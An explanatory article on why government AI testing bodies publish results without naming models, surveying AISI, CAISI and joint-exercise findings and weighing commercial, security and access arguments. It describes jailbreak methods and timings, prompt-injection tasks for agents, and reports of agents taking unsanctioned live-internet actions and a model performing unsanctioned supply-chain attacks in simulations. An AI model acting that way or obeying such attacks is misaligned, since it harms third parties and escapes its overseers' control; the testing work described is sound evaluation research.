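# Why government AI testers withhold the names of the models they test, and what it costs

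## What does it mean to publish a government AI test without naming the model?

Government institutes in several countries now test AI models for dangerous abilities and weak protections, and they publish part of what they find. When they leave out a model's name, readers learn the results but not whose product was tested. For example, the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 describes how testers broke through the protections of one leading AI system in 10 minutes, while another took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. The report names neither system, so readers cannot tell which product had the weaker protections.

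### The testing bodies

The British institute (AISI) began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name on 14 February 2025. Its job is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. *Our First Year* (November 2024), by Ilott and Leung, then its director and chief technology officer, counted 16 models tested in the first year. By the end of 2025 the total had passed 30.

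The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (May 2026), CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then.

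Both institutes belong to a group of national institutes that runs joint tests and writes shared guidance. Its other members come from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Singapore. The group started in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Like the two institutes, it has since dropped "safety" from its name. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) reported that in December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with AISI as coordinator.

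None of the three licenses AI models. Ilott and Leung wrote that AISI's tests are not "government safety certificates" and that the institute never endorses a model as safe. A month earlier, the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) had given a scientific reason for this caution: the methods were too new to support a confident assurance about any system. The British government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) says that regulation is left to existing regulators, who look at how people use AI in particular settings. NIST describes CAISI's work as testing, joint research and the development of good practice. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission statement* (2024) calls its founding members "technical organisations".

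When an authority licenses a product, buyers can see from the licence which product passed. Government AI testers do not issue anything like a licence, so if they leave a model's name out of a publication, there is usually no other official record of it.

### How testers get hold of a model

Government testers can get access to some models without special help from the developer. They can use a chatbot or its programming interface as any customer would, or download an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can copy, and run it on government computers. The AI Security Institute's *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* (May 2024) reports tests of five language models that the public was already using, with attacks limited to standard queries through the developers' interfaces. The institute's *Updates on AISI's work* includes a July 2026 comparison that names two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek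 V4-Pro, and measures how far they lag behind closed ones.

Other tests depend on access that developers grant voluntarily. They can share a model months before its public release, a checkpoint (a saved version of a model that may still change), or a version with weaker safeguards. In October 2024, AISI's staff asked for a "Helpful Only" version of each model, which lacks the training to refuse harmful requests. They also asked to be able to switch off other protections and train the model further on chosen tasks. They wanted this access because when a model refuses to discuss a toxin, a tester can't tell whether it lacks the knowledge or is blocked from sharing it, and anyone who later gets around the block will get whatever knowledge the model has.

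CAISI works similarly. Developers frequently give it models with reduced or removed safeguards, NIST says, and its agreements allow testing in classified settings. CAISI announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Nextgov/FCW reported in *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* that the May 2026 agreements with those three companies also build on earlier voluntary ones.

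Government testers sometimes withhold models' names even when they don't depend on a developer's goodwill for access. All five models in AISI's May 2024 publication were open to the public, and AISI still withheld their names.

### What the tests measure

A capability test measures how well a model performs a task, which is roughly how the International Network's guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES, 2026), defines it. In May 2024 AISI put more than 600 privately written questions on chemistry and biology to the five models it was testing and compared their answers with those of human experts. It also gave some of the models software jobs that would take a skilled engineer less than an hour, and the better models finished 20 to 40 percent of them.

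A safeguard test measures how hard it is to get past the measures that stop a model from answering harmful requests, such as refusal training and output filters. The tester acts as an attacker and looks for a jailbreak, an input that gets the model to answer a request its safeguards should block. A simple example from AISI's 2024 publication tells the model to start its reply with words of agreement. A universal jailbreak works across many harmful requests. The 10 minutes and the seven hours in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* are the times an expert needed to find a universal jailbreak for requests about biological misuse. The 10-minute jailbreak used a weakness that was already public, while the seven-hour one required a new attack. By then, AISI had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested.

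In their 2024 safeguard tests, AISI's testers recorded whether the model complied. They also used a separate set of harmless questions to check whether the attack had made the model's answers worse, since harmful instructions are less dangerous if they contain errors. They saw no substantial drop in answer quality.

AISI compared models' scores on a standard science benchmark with their resistance to attack and found almost no correlation (an R² of 0.097, where 1 would mean that one score fully predicts the other). Its explanation is that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort the developer puts into them. If that is right, withholding a model's name removes more information from a safeguard result than from a capability result. A curve of rising capability across unnamed models still shows how far the technology has advanced, but a safeguard result largely reflects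 one company's work on one product, so readers who don't know the product lose most of what the test found.

### Degrees of withholding

Testers can hold back a model's identity to different degrees:

- Pseudonymous results: the publisher gives each model a stand-in label. AISI's five models of May 2024 appear as Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow.
- Unlabelled results: the publisher gives an aggregate, or an unmarked point on a chart. Many charts in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* trace the best score that any model had reached by each date, without showing which model reached it.
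- Refusal to say whether a test took place: Kanishka Narayan (2026), in *Grok*, a minister's written answer to the UK Parliament, declined to say whether AISI had assessed xAI's chatbot before launch.
- No publication: CAISI's 40-odd evaluations include some of models that were still unreleased in May 2026, and NIST's announcement gave the public only the total.

A pseudonym still lets readers connect one model's results across tests. In the 2024 publication, the model called "Green" completed less than 10 percent of the short software jobs, did marginally worse than human experts on the science questions, and complied with up to 28 percent of AISI's private harmful questions when no attack was used. So a fairly weak model was also fairly compliant. Readers can't make this kind of connection from an unlabelled chart of the best score so far, because each step in the line may belong to a different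 developer.

Each label applies only within its own document, though. In the joint test of AI agents reported in *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), "Model B" is a smaller open-weight model. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses the same label for the leading system that held out for seven hours, and nothing connects the two.

Ministers have refused to say whether particular models were tested at all. In January 2026 a member of parliament pointed out that Google DeepMind had given AISI early access to its Gemini 3 model, and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the government gives no "running commentary" on which models it tests or has access to, citing commercial and security sensitivities, and added that AISI aims to publish results where it can. Narayan (2026)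 gave much the same answer in March, when asked what information the department held on any AISI assessment of Grok. Readers of a pseudonymous result at least know that a test happened and how it came out, but these answers left the public unable to tell whether any result existed.

Until December 2025, the AI Security Institute (AISI) shared its results mainly inside government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

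One publication can mix several of these practices. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes agents that took unsanctioned action on the live internet during a cyber test, and reports 122 runs across seven models. It names the two models whose agents took such action, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which account for 78 of the runs. It does not name the five models used in the other 44.

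### What a full identity includes

Even when a report names the model, readers may not know exactly what the testers examined. The name "GPT-5.6 Sol" identifies the developer and the model, but not the checkpoint, the safeguards that were switched on, or the test settings.

Checkpoints matter because developers sometimes change a model without changing its name. *Version Drift*, by tairc, discusses a study in which the March and June versions of GPT-4 behaved differently, so a reference to "GPT-4 performance" was incomplete without the version. AISI's list of posts includes a November 2024 report on an "upgraded" Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which shared its name with an earlier model, and a report a year later on a "pre-release snapshot" of Claude Opus 4.5. AISI staff have also considered doing most of their testing on "proxy" models, which are available earlier than the final product and closely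 resemble it, but they conceded that nobody had yet worked out how to define a close enough resemblance. When the colour-coded results came out, Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) pointed out that readers knew neither the models' names nor whether the institute had had access to the latest versions.

The 2026 incident shows why identifying a tested model should include stating its safeguards. AISI had disabled the developers' filters against cyber misuse for that test, and it said the models are not commercially available in those configurations. A customer who reads only the two models' names could think the findings describe products on sale.

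Test settings can change a model's score considerably, so two testers could name the same model and correctly report different scores. These settings include the wording of the prompts, the randomness of the model's output, the computing budget, and the scaffold, which is the software that lets a model use tools and work through several steps. When AISI improved the scaffold around one leading model, the model's score on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points with no change to the model. NAAIMES adds that a prompt poorly suited to a model reveals little about what the model could do with a better one.

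A report can withhold a model's name and still describe the model and the test in detail. Seah and colleagues list each model's relative size, whether its weights are open and what its developer says about the languages it supports. They also describe the scaffold and the scoring rules at length.

### Names and test content

Testers also withhold the questions, the model answers and the methods of attack used in their tests. Withholding this content raises different issues from withholding names, but the two are easy to confuse because both leave gaps in a publication.

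Testers hide test content mainly to prevent misuse. A question set that checks whether a model can help make a weapon has to contain correct answers about making weapons, so AISI does not publish the details of its high-risk tasks. Testers also want to avoid contamination, because public test questions can end up in the training data of later models and raise their scores without any gain in ability. NIST has begun a programme that tests models on blind datasets, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

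Neither reason requires a tester to hide the model's name. AISI's 2026 incident report names two models while describing the cyber challenge only in outline. Seah and colleagues instead identify the public benchmarks from which they took most of their tasks, including the 28 fraud tasks from a set called AgentHarm, but do not name the models they tested.

Official guidance on what to disclose is recent. In the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* (February 2026), the Network's members agreed that evaluations should be transparent and in principle repeatable, but listed what to share as an open question. The Canadian AI Safety Institute offered an answer that July in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, hosted by Canada's industry department (ISED). The institute includes the model under test, with its version and settings, in the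 minimum information evaluators should provide. It recommends withholding dangerous datasets, insights from adversarial testing, and test sets at risk of contamination.

The two questions are most closely linked for jailbreak results, because naming a model beside a measured weakness could help an attacker choose where to start. The Canadian authors ask evaluators to consider carefully what outsiders could infer from the details they release, and would share attack methods only with developers and other trusted parties. They do not list the model's name among the things to withhold.

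## Which government results have been published without model names?

AISI left the models' names out of the first test results it published, in May 2024. The main publications without model names since then are the reports of the International Network's joint exercises and AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. They differ a good deal in how much a reader can still learn about any one model.

### The colour-coded results of May 2024

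The AI Security Institute (AISI) published its results on 20 May 2024, just before an AI summit in Seoul. According to AISI's *Fourth progress report*, the tests took place that April. The institute described the five colour-coded models only as released by "major labs". It noted in brackets that it had anonymised them but gave no reason, and it did not say whether they came from five different companies.

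AISI tested hacking skills with "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the player has to break into or decode something to find a hidden piece of text. All five models had three tries at each of 83 public puzzles written for school students and 12 for university students. The best models solved more than half of the school puzzles. On the university set, they sometimes reverse-engineered a file but solved none of the other kinds of problem. AISI also developed ten private puzzles in case the models had seen the public ones in training, and the models did about as well on the private set.

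For the 600-odd science questions, AISI compared the five models with people who had PhDs or relevant work experience. These experts could search the web and spend up to an hour on each question, and most models performed about as well as them. Purple beat the experts on questions that asked for ideas in advanced biology, where it suggested, for instance, particular versions of the gene-editing technique CRISPR. Yellow gave partial or incomplete answers more often than the experts or the other models. This finding is less certain than the others because an automated grader marked the answers, and its disagreements with human graders were over partial credit. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, was 0.52 between the grader and the humans, compared with 0.8 between one human and another.

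Only Purple, Green and Blue took the software tests, which included short jobs and long ones that would take a skilled engineer between four and 20 hours. No model finished any of the long jobs. AISI writes in one sentence that all three models attempted them, and in another that Green did not.

The safeguard results cover Red, Purple, Green and Blue. When the testers asked harmful questions directly, most models rarely complied, but Green did so up to 28 percent of the time. The testers then designed one attack for each model, which either put the question into a template or built a prompt around it in a few automated steps. They tuned each attack on a small set of questions and measured it on others to check that it worked generally. With five tries per question, every model answered almost every question at least once. The attacks removed most of the difference between the models, so Green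 stands out mainly when nobody is attempting a jailbreak.

| Test | Red | Purple | Green | Blue | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking puzzles | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Chemistry and biology questions | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Short software jobs | no result | 20–40% completed | under 10% completed | 20–40% completed | no result |
| Long software jobs | no result | none completed | no result | none completed | no result |
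| Harmful questions | yes | yes | yes | yes | no result |

AISI said it had focused on the most capable models for some problems. That may be why Red and Yellow have no software results, although AISI ran those tests on Green, which did badly. AISI did not explain why Yellow has no safeguard results, yet it wrote in its summary that all the tested models remain highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks. A reader could easily take "all" to mean five models, but the published evidence covers four.

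AISI gave each developer detailed findings about its own model so that the developer could assess and improve the model's safety. The company behind Green could therefore find out how readily its model answered harmful questions, but people using Green at the time could not. Outsiders immediately started guessing the models' names. Tech.eu quoted Zoe Kleinman, the BBC's technology editor, who doubted that AISI had tested GPT-4o or Google's Project Astra.

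AISI published reports naming two models at the end of 2024, but it did not publish most of its work. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reported that AISI had evaluated 22 "anonymised models", when those two reports were still the only detailed ones.

### The International Network's joint exercises

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes at first named the models it tested. Its November 2024 pilot, described in its *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, used a single model, which Korea AISI identifies as Llama 3.1 405B. While the next exercise was still under way, Yoo (2025) reported in January, in *Google, Mistral AI models tested for language, cultural risks*, that the head of South Korea's institute had named both developers, Google and Mistral AI.

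The Network released a summary of that second exercise in Paris in February 2025. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025) names the models as Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B), both open-weight. The members tested whether the two models' safeguards held up in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. They also ran Mistral Large through two sets of hacking tasks, one of which produced 130,000 samples. In the copy hosted by Japan's institute, the overview calls the model used in the hacking tasks just "an open weight model", and the name appears a page later. The overview in Singapore AISI's copy includes the name.

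The summary gives no scores for either model. The Network's full report on its second exercise, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), gives the scores under the labels Model A and Model B. It also names the models as Mistral Large and Gemma 2, but does not identify which is which, and states that the specific results "will remain anonymised".

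The scores differ enough for that link to matter. The testers used about 700 English prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking, and translated all or some of them into each of the other languages. Human reviewers judged whether each answer was safe and relevant. On average, 85.1 percent of Model A's answers were acceptable, compared with 73.7 percent of Model B's. In Kiswahili the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points, depending on the type of harm. Anyone choosing between Mistral Large and Gemma 2 for a Kiswahili service could not tell from these results which of the two was the much safer model.

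Vij and colleagues describe the exercise as a study of how safeguards vary between languages, and their general findings make sense without model names. Protection was usually slightly weaker outside English, and it was weakest against jailbreaks. Privacy was an exception, with Model A scoring about 8 percent lower in English than in its best other language, and Model B about 14 percent lower. The results are limited because most came from a single run in each language and few reviewers checked one another's work.

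In the third exercise the names disappeared altogether. The Network published it on 17 July 2025, a date given in European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025), during a meeting in Vancouver. This time the members tested agents, which are models that can use tools and carry out a task in several steps. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the work on hacking. Seah and colleagues used six labels:

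| Label | Role | Type of model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | agent | larger, closed | passed 46% of tasks on average |
| Model B | agent | smaller, open-weight | passed 23% of tasks on average |
| Model C | judge of the agents | large, closed | disagreed with human reviewers on about 23% of tasks |
| Model D | judge of the agents | smaller, open-weight | disagreed with human reviewers on about 28% of tasks |
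| Model E | hacking | open-source | kept trying for longer |
| Model F | hacking | open-source | gave up sooner |

The letters do not refer to the same models as in the earlier exercise. Model A was open-weight in the language tests but closed in the agent tests.

The requirements for passing depended on the task. The agent had to refuse plainly harmful requests, such as finding a fake passport. Some tasks were harmless in themselves but led the agent to a file or web page containing a malicious instruction, which it had to ignore. Others were harmless but risky, such as posting a batch of messages when one contained a password, and the agent had to leave out the password or ask the user what to do. Model A's pass rate ranged from about 33 to 57 percent across nine languages, and Model B's from about 14 to 35 percent.

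The Network said it was mainly interested in how to test agents, and less in the results or the models' abilities. The scores call for caution, partly because each model had only 156 tasks per language, so a gap of two percentage points amounts to about three tasks. The testers also counted some technical failures on harmless tasks as fails, so an agent could fail for lack of skill. In English, the agents failed to carry out about 30 percent of the harmless tasks.

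However, the 23-point gap between the two models amounts to about 36 tasks per language, and Seah and colleagues found Model A ahead in every language. The lead may reflect both skill and safety, but it is too large and consistent to be explained by the small sample. The members' focus on method explains why they did not present the exercise as a ranking, but the difference between the two models is still informative.

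Some lessons about testing methods also depend on which model was tested. In the hacking tests, the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office changed one setting at a time. Model F became less accurate when they raised the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, while Model E hardly changed. They concluded that testers should tune such settings separately for each model. The result would help a tester elsewhere who was about to examine Model F, but without the model's name that tester would not know it applied. Other lessons are useful even without the model's name, such as the finding that doubling the length of an attempt from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model processes) produced almost no extra successes.

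South Korea's institute added tests to see whether a model's size affected its safety. It also withheld the models' names, labelling them with Greek letters from "Model α-small" to "Model δ". Larger models usually passed more often, but on fraud tasks the larger version of Model β did worse than the smaller one, and the testers could not establish why. They suspected that the judging model had mislabelled some failures, or that a larger model may carry out more of a harmful task where a smaller one would refuse. France ran another variation on a model of its own choice, which it also did not name.

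The third exercise has 12 labels, counting the Greek letters, and ten of them stand for open models. Testing an open model requires no special access, so the Network cannot have withheld all the names to protect developers that had granted it. The Network had named open models in both earlier exercises. In July 2025, its members tested closed models alongside open ones for the first time, and they anonymised all of them.

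### The *Frontier AI Trends Report*

The December 2025 report from the AI Security Institute (AISI) covers far more models but gives less detail about each. It draws on two years of tests on more than 30 systems released between 2022 and October 2025. AISI repeated most tasks ten times for each model. Many of the charts plot only the best score so far, so they show little about any particular product.

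The headline results concern the speed of change:

- Hacking: in late 2023 the best models completed less than 9 percent of tasks suited to someone with a year or so of experience. By late 2025 the figure was 50 percent. That year AISI also tested the first model to complete any task that usually calls for more than ten years' experience.
- Length of hacking tasks: in early 2023 models could handle tasks that take an expert less than ten minutes, and by mid-2025 tasks of more than an hour. AISI estimated that the length doubled roughly every eight months or faster.
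- Software: success on tasks of an hour or more rose from under 5 percent in late 2023 to over 40 percent by mid-2025.
- Biology: the best model scored up to 60 percent higher than human experts on open-ended questions. The experts' own score was 38 percent, so this puts the model at about 61 percent.
- Self-replication: on simplified versions of the steps a model would need to copy itself across the internet, the best score rose from under 5 percent in early 2023 to over 60 percent in summer 2025. Two models passed that mark.

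AISI also found that non-experts writing laboratory instructions for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of producing a workable version if they used models rather than only the internet.

Readers can follow these trends without model names. AISI wrote in an appendix, "We do not label specific models or companies," and explained that it aimed to illustrate broad trends, not to compare individual models or developers. That is a fair description of most of the report.

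Even on AISI's trend charts, readers can't tell without model names which points are affected by a known flaw in the data. AISI plotted each model by its original release date, but in some cases it had tested a later checkpoint. Later versions often do better, so some older models may look stronger for their date than they were, which would make progress since then look slower. AISI acknowledged this and said it affected some models released before 2025.

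The policy fits the chapter on safeguards less well, because much of that chapter compares products. Besides the 40-fold difference in the effort needed to break two leading systems, AISI found that basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some very recent systems, while others resisted specialists for many hours. It pointed to differences in effort and to companies' decisions about which systems should get the best defences. AISI published these findings about particular companies' conduct without naming the companies.

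AISI does name two developers in the same chapter, both favourably. It wrote that safeguards against biological misuse had improved after companies added new layers of protection, such as OpenAI's Deliberative Alignment, a safety training method, and Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which monitor conversations as they happen. It did not say that either company had made the system that lasted seven hours, so it technically followed its policy on labels. But readers see two companies named for good safeguards and none named for bad ones. This benefits OpenAI, Anthropic and the companies behind the weak systems. Developers with good safeguards that AISI did not mention lose out, because readers can't distinguish them from the developers with weak ones.

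AISI was more willing to name companies outside its model tests. Its chapter on emotional dependence names CharacterAI, a service for talking to AI characters, and describes how users reacted on Reddit to outages. During one outage they posted at more than 30 times the usual rate, and many described anxiety, restlessness or other symptoms of withdrawal. The posts were public, so AISI didn't need any company's permission to read them.

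The labels also cause some confusion within the report. "Model B" is the well-defended system in the chapter on safeguards. In the chapter on political persuasion, AISI compared the accuracy of three models, and "Model B" lost the least when told to fill its arguments with facts. The report doesn't indicate whether these are the same model, so a careful reader can't combine the two results the way one could combine Green's in 2024.

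According to the *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet*, the government published the report to strengthen transparency, build trust and give a clear picture of what the most advanced systems can and cannot do. The report did make the overall state of AI more transparent, because AISI had until then kept most of its results within government and the companies. But the public learned less about any single system than it had from the colour-coded results of 2024, in which each model kept the same label throughout.

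### Publications in 2026

The AI Security Institute (AISI) said in December 2025 that it aimed to publish regular editions of the report, but by late October 2026 its list of posts included no second edition. AISI has updated some of the figures separately and has begun to name models in those updates.

The clearest case is the estimate of how fast hacking ability is growing. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026), AISI had cut its estimate of the doubling time from eight months to 4.7 by February 2026. The new figure was for tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time and covered only the period since late 2024. In May, AISI added that two models, which it named as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had since risen well above the faster trend. Both succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in the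 set, so the test could no longer measure them properly.

AISI also began naming models in its results from simulated attacks on computer networks. A chart in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* had shown each model in its own row, without a name. In May 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview had completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete an attack on a simulated industrial control system, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Reports on single models that year, including those on Kimi K3 and GPT-6 Astra, name the model in the title. AISI wrote the Kimi K3 report with CAISI.

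Anonymous results still appeared in 2026, but most came from older tests. The reports by Vij and colleagues and by Seah and colleagues came out as papers in January, almost a year after the Paris summary and six months after the Vancouver meeting. The Network kept labels in place of model names in both. AISI lists no fourth joint exercise. The main new case is AISI's own incident report, which leaves five models unnamed.

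## Why do testing bodies withhold the names?

Officials have said very little about why they withhold the names. The closest to a general explanation is a two-sentence written answer to Parliament on 14 January 2026 from Narayan, a junior minister at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Narayan cited "commercial and security sensitivities" but did not specify whose commercial interests are at stake or what the security risk is.

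### What officials have said

The question was about which developers had given AISI early access, a slightly different matter from anonymous results. Only the last sentence of the answer concerns publication. It implies that the same two sensitivities limit which results AISI publishes, but it does not cover leaving a model's name out of a published result.

AISI's early statements also don't specifically explain why it withholds model names. In February 2024, the AI Safety Institute (2024) wrote that it aimed to publish "a select portion" of its results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive and national security information. Nine months later, Ilott and Leung explained that AISI could not release everything because results often contain sensitive material.

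The AI Security Institute (AISI) gave a different sort of reason for leaving names out of the *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It wanted to show trends, not compare developers. This explains why the report didn't need names, but it doesn't identify any harm that names would have caused. A chart can show a trend and still name the models, as AISI's 2026 updates on hacking ability did.

Journalists have heard safety given as a more specific reason. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four AISI experts getting a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax at home. The newspaper agreed to withhold the chatbot's name "for safety reasons".

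The other common explanations are that testers fear developers would stop sharing their models, or worry that named scores would make an unfair ranking. Both are inferences, since none of these statements mentions either one. The official phrase, "commercial sensitivities", is also ambiguous. It could mean secrets that a developer has shared with AISI or sales that it would lose after a bad result.

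### Commercial harm from a bad result

One argument for withholding names is that buyers trust official results, so a bad one would drive customers away from the developer. On this view, a government should not cause that loss without a good reason, and publishing a report on general trends is not one.

Publishing a poor result under a model's name could plausibly cost its developer sales. In DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the government justified creating AISI partly on the ground that outsiders could not verify companies' tests of their own models, and it wanted evaluations that were independent of commercial pressure. Buyers would have good reason to take such evaluations seriously, although there seems to be no public estimate of what a named government result has cost any developer.

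The argument gives weaker grounds for thinking the loss would be wrong. If customers leave a product because they learn that its safeguards are poor, the developer loses sales it made partly because they didn't know. Some of those customers would go to a competitor with better safeguards, so withholding the names protects the developer's sales at the competitor's expense. The tester therefore affects the market whether or not it publishes the names.

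The AI Security Institute (AISI) does not always treat commercial harm as decisive. In September 2026 it published a report titled *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people rely on, and AISI found that the model did this more often than OpenAI's earlier models. AISI named the model even though this is probably among the results a developer would least want published about its product.

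If a tester wants to shield weak products, it has to withhold the names of strong ones too, even though developers have no commercial reason to hide good results. If it named only the models that did well, readers would soon assume that every unnamed model had done badly.

### Security

A published weakness might help an attacker choose a target. For this to justify withholding the name, several things have to be true at once:

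- People can use the product now, with the weakness still in it.
- Attackers would not easily discover the weakness without the publication.
- Knowing the name would save them a significant amount of work.
- The extra danger outweighs the benefit of warning the product's users.

The anthrax case may well meet these conditions. The experts used a custom algorithm to send the chatbot thousands of automated prompts until its safeguards failed, and the possible harm was extreme. Yet The New York Times also reported that AISI had broken the safeguards on a model it did name, OpenAI's newest ChatGPT, and obtained hacking advice in about six hours. The article does not explain why one model was named and the other was not. It may be because instructions for a biological weapon are more dangerous than hacking advice, or because OpenAI had already fixed the weakness, but both explanations are guesses.

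How much a system's name helps attackers depends on the kind of weakness. If the *Frontier AI Trends Report* had named the system that was broken in 10 minutes, attackers would have had almost everything they needed to break it, because the technique was already public. If it had named the system that held out for seven hours, they would have learned mainly that they should try something else. Security was therefore a good reason to withhold the weaker system's name, at least until its developer fixed the problem, but a poor reason to withhold the stronger system's name.

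Attackers can also find weak products without being told the names. They can try a known jailbreak on half a dozen chatbots in an afternoon, and AISI had already reported breaking every system it tested. A name would save them some of that effort, but ordinary customers can't reasonably run the same experiment, so they are more likely than attackers to depend on the published result.

Once a developer has fixed a weakness, there is much less reason to hide it. Xander Davies, who leads the AISI team that simulates attacks, told the newspaper that companies try to fix what his team finds and then report back. In September, NIST (2025) drew attention to blog posts in which OpenAI and Anthropic described security improvements that followed testing by CAISI and AISI. Both companies were evidently willing to be publicly associated with weaknesses they had dealt with. This supports withholding a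 model's name for a time, but not permanently.

Open-weight models are an exception. Waiting to name them does not help, because, as the AI Security Institute (AISI) pointed out, a developer cannot patch a jailbreak in copies that other people already hold. AISI also noted that anyone with the weights can cheaply remove the model's training to refuse and switch off any separate filters. Naming the model therefore adds little to the danger, since someone who wants a harmful answer from an open model doesn't need a government report to choose one.

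"Security" could also refer to the tester's own security. A current list of the unreleased models that the AI Security Institute (AISI) can use would interest spies and thieves. In 2024 AISI described using one code name for each main AI company and another for each pre-release exercise, so that staff outside the testing team would not know which model was involved. The risk of spying or theft is a sensible reason to keep quiet about tests in progress, but it has little bearing on a report published months after the model's public release.

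### Voluntary access

AISI cannot force a developer to hand over a model. Narayan told Parliament in October 2025 that AISI tests models "in voluntary collaboration" with developers. By May 2026, every major US developer of the most advanced models had also joined the American government's voluntary testing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

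The argument for anonymity is that a developer harmed by a named result may refuse to share its next model. The government would then learn less about the most advanced systems, and learn it later. Because the testing is mainly meant to give early warning, that loss would be worse than omitting some names from a public report.

The most common inference about AISI's motives is probably that it withholds names to protect its access to models, and the worry about access is realistic. In May 2024 Computer Weekly reported that a House of Commons committee was concerned by suggestions that AISI had been unable to test unreleased models, despite AI companies' promises at the 2023 summit. The committee asked the government to confirm which models AISI had tested. AISI was still trying to establish access at that point.

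Developers might not withdraw if testers named their models, because they would lose the benefits of the tests. Skilled attackers work on their products, and the government can draw on secret knowledge about weapons and hostile groups that a company would struggle to obtain. The *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* describes the findings as helping companies to strengthen safeguards and decide about releases. The record of named results is the place to check whether any developer has withdrawn after a named result.

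The government's silence also weakens its bargaining position. If the public knew which developers shared their models, a company that stopped would have to explain itself to customers, journalists and members of parliament. Because ministers will not say who has granted access, a company can refuse or withdraw it without outsiders noticing. The January answer therefore makes it easier for developers to withhold access, which is the risk the access argument is based on.

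A legal power to demand models would remove the problem. Ilott and Leung wrote in November 2024 that the government planned to put AISI on a statutory footing, and they expected this to give it more power and independence. Nearly a year later, Narayan still described the collaboration as voluntary.

### Unequal tests

If AISI spends two days testing one model and three weeks testing another, the second will probably look more dangerous, because the testers had more time to find out what it could do. A reader who saw both names would be tempted to rank the models, and the ranking would partly measure the testers' effort.

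The AI Security Institute (AISI) may test some models more thoroughly than others. In October 2024 it described a pilot scheme with three levels of testing. Light tests are automated and take a few days. If they find something worrying, AISI moves to standard tests, which take a week or two and include new attacks and some work by human experts. The most intensive level can take several weeks. The models that look most dangerous at the start therefore get the most thorough testing. AISI also said a key question was how much effort to spend getting the best performance out of each model, and how that would affect comparisons between models.

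Some of the models in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* also had different safeguards from the public versions, and the AI Security Institute warned readers not to make too much of small differences.

But these problems do not affect all results equally. In the Network's joint exercises, each pair of models faced the same tasks in the same languages, so the testers could compare them fairly directly. Where a comparison is unsound, replacing the names with letters does not fix it. AISI published the 40-fold gap between two systems as a finding, with a chart showing them side by side. It should have done so only if the tests were equal enough to support the comparison, and in that case fairness is not a reason to hide which system was which.

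A faulty result about an anonymous "Model A" damages no company's reputation, but the same result about a named product might. Testers therefore have a reason to check their work with the developer before naming the model, and to publish the amount of effort and the settings next to the score.

### Confidential versions

The case for secrecy is strongest when a developer shares a model before announcing it. The model's existence, release date and abilities are then valuable to competitors, and the tester knows them only because the developer trusted it. Publishing them would betray that trust and might be unlawful. In 2023, DSIT suggested that AISI could play this role as a "trusted intermediary" in a field where competition law and worries about intellectual property limit what companies can tell one another.

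The need for most of this secrecy ends when a developer releases the model, because its name and existence are then public. Some details may stay confidential for longer, such as how a filter works or how an unfinished checkpoint differed from the final product, but a tester can leave those out and still name the model.

The argument does not apply to the January question, which asked about access to the companies' most recent models "prior to their public release" and so concerned products that had since come out. An answer from the minister would have revealed only whether each company had cooperated, not the existence of an unannounced model, and Google DeepMind's cooperation over Gemini 3 was already public.

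### Which reasons apply to which models

These arguments apply to different models, and only some of them survive a model's release:

| Reason | Unreleased version | Public closed product | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost sales | applies, especially just before a launch | applies | applies less if the developer earns little from the model |
| Help to attackers | little effect until release | applies until the developer fixes the weakness | little effect, since anyone can remove the safeguards |
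| Loss of access | applies | applies only if the developer also shares other versions | applies only if the developer also shares other versions |
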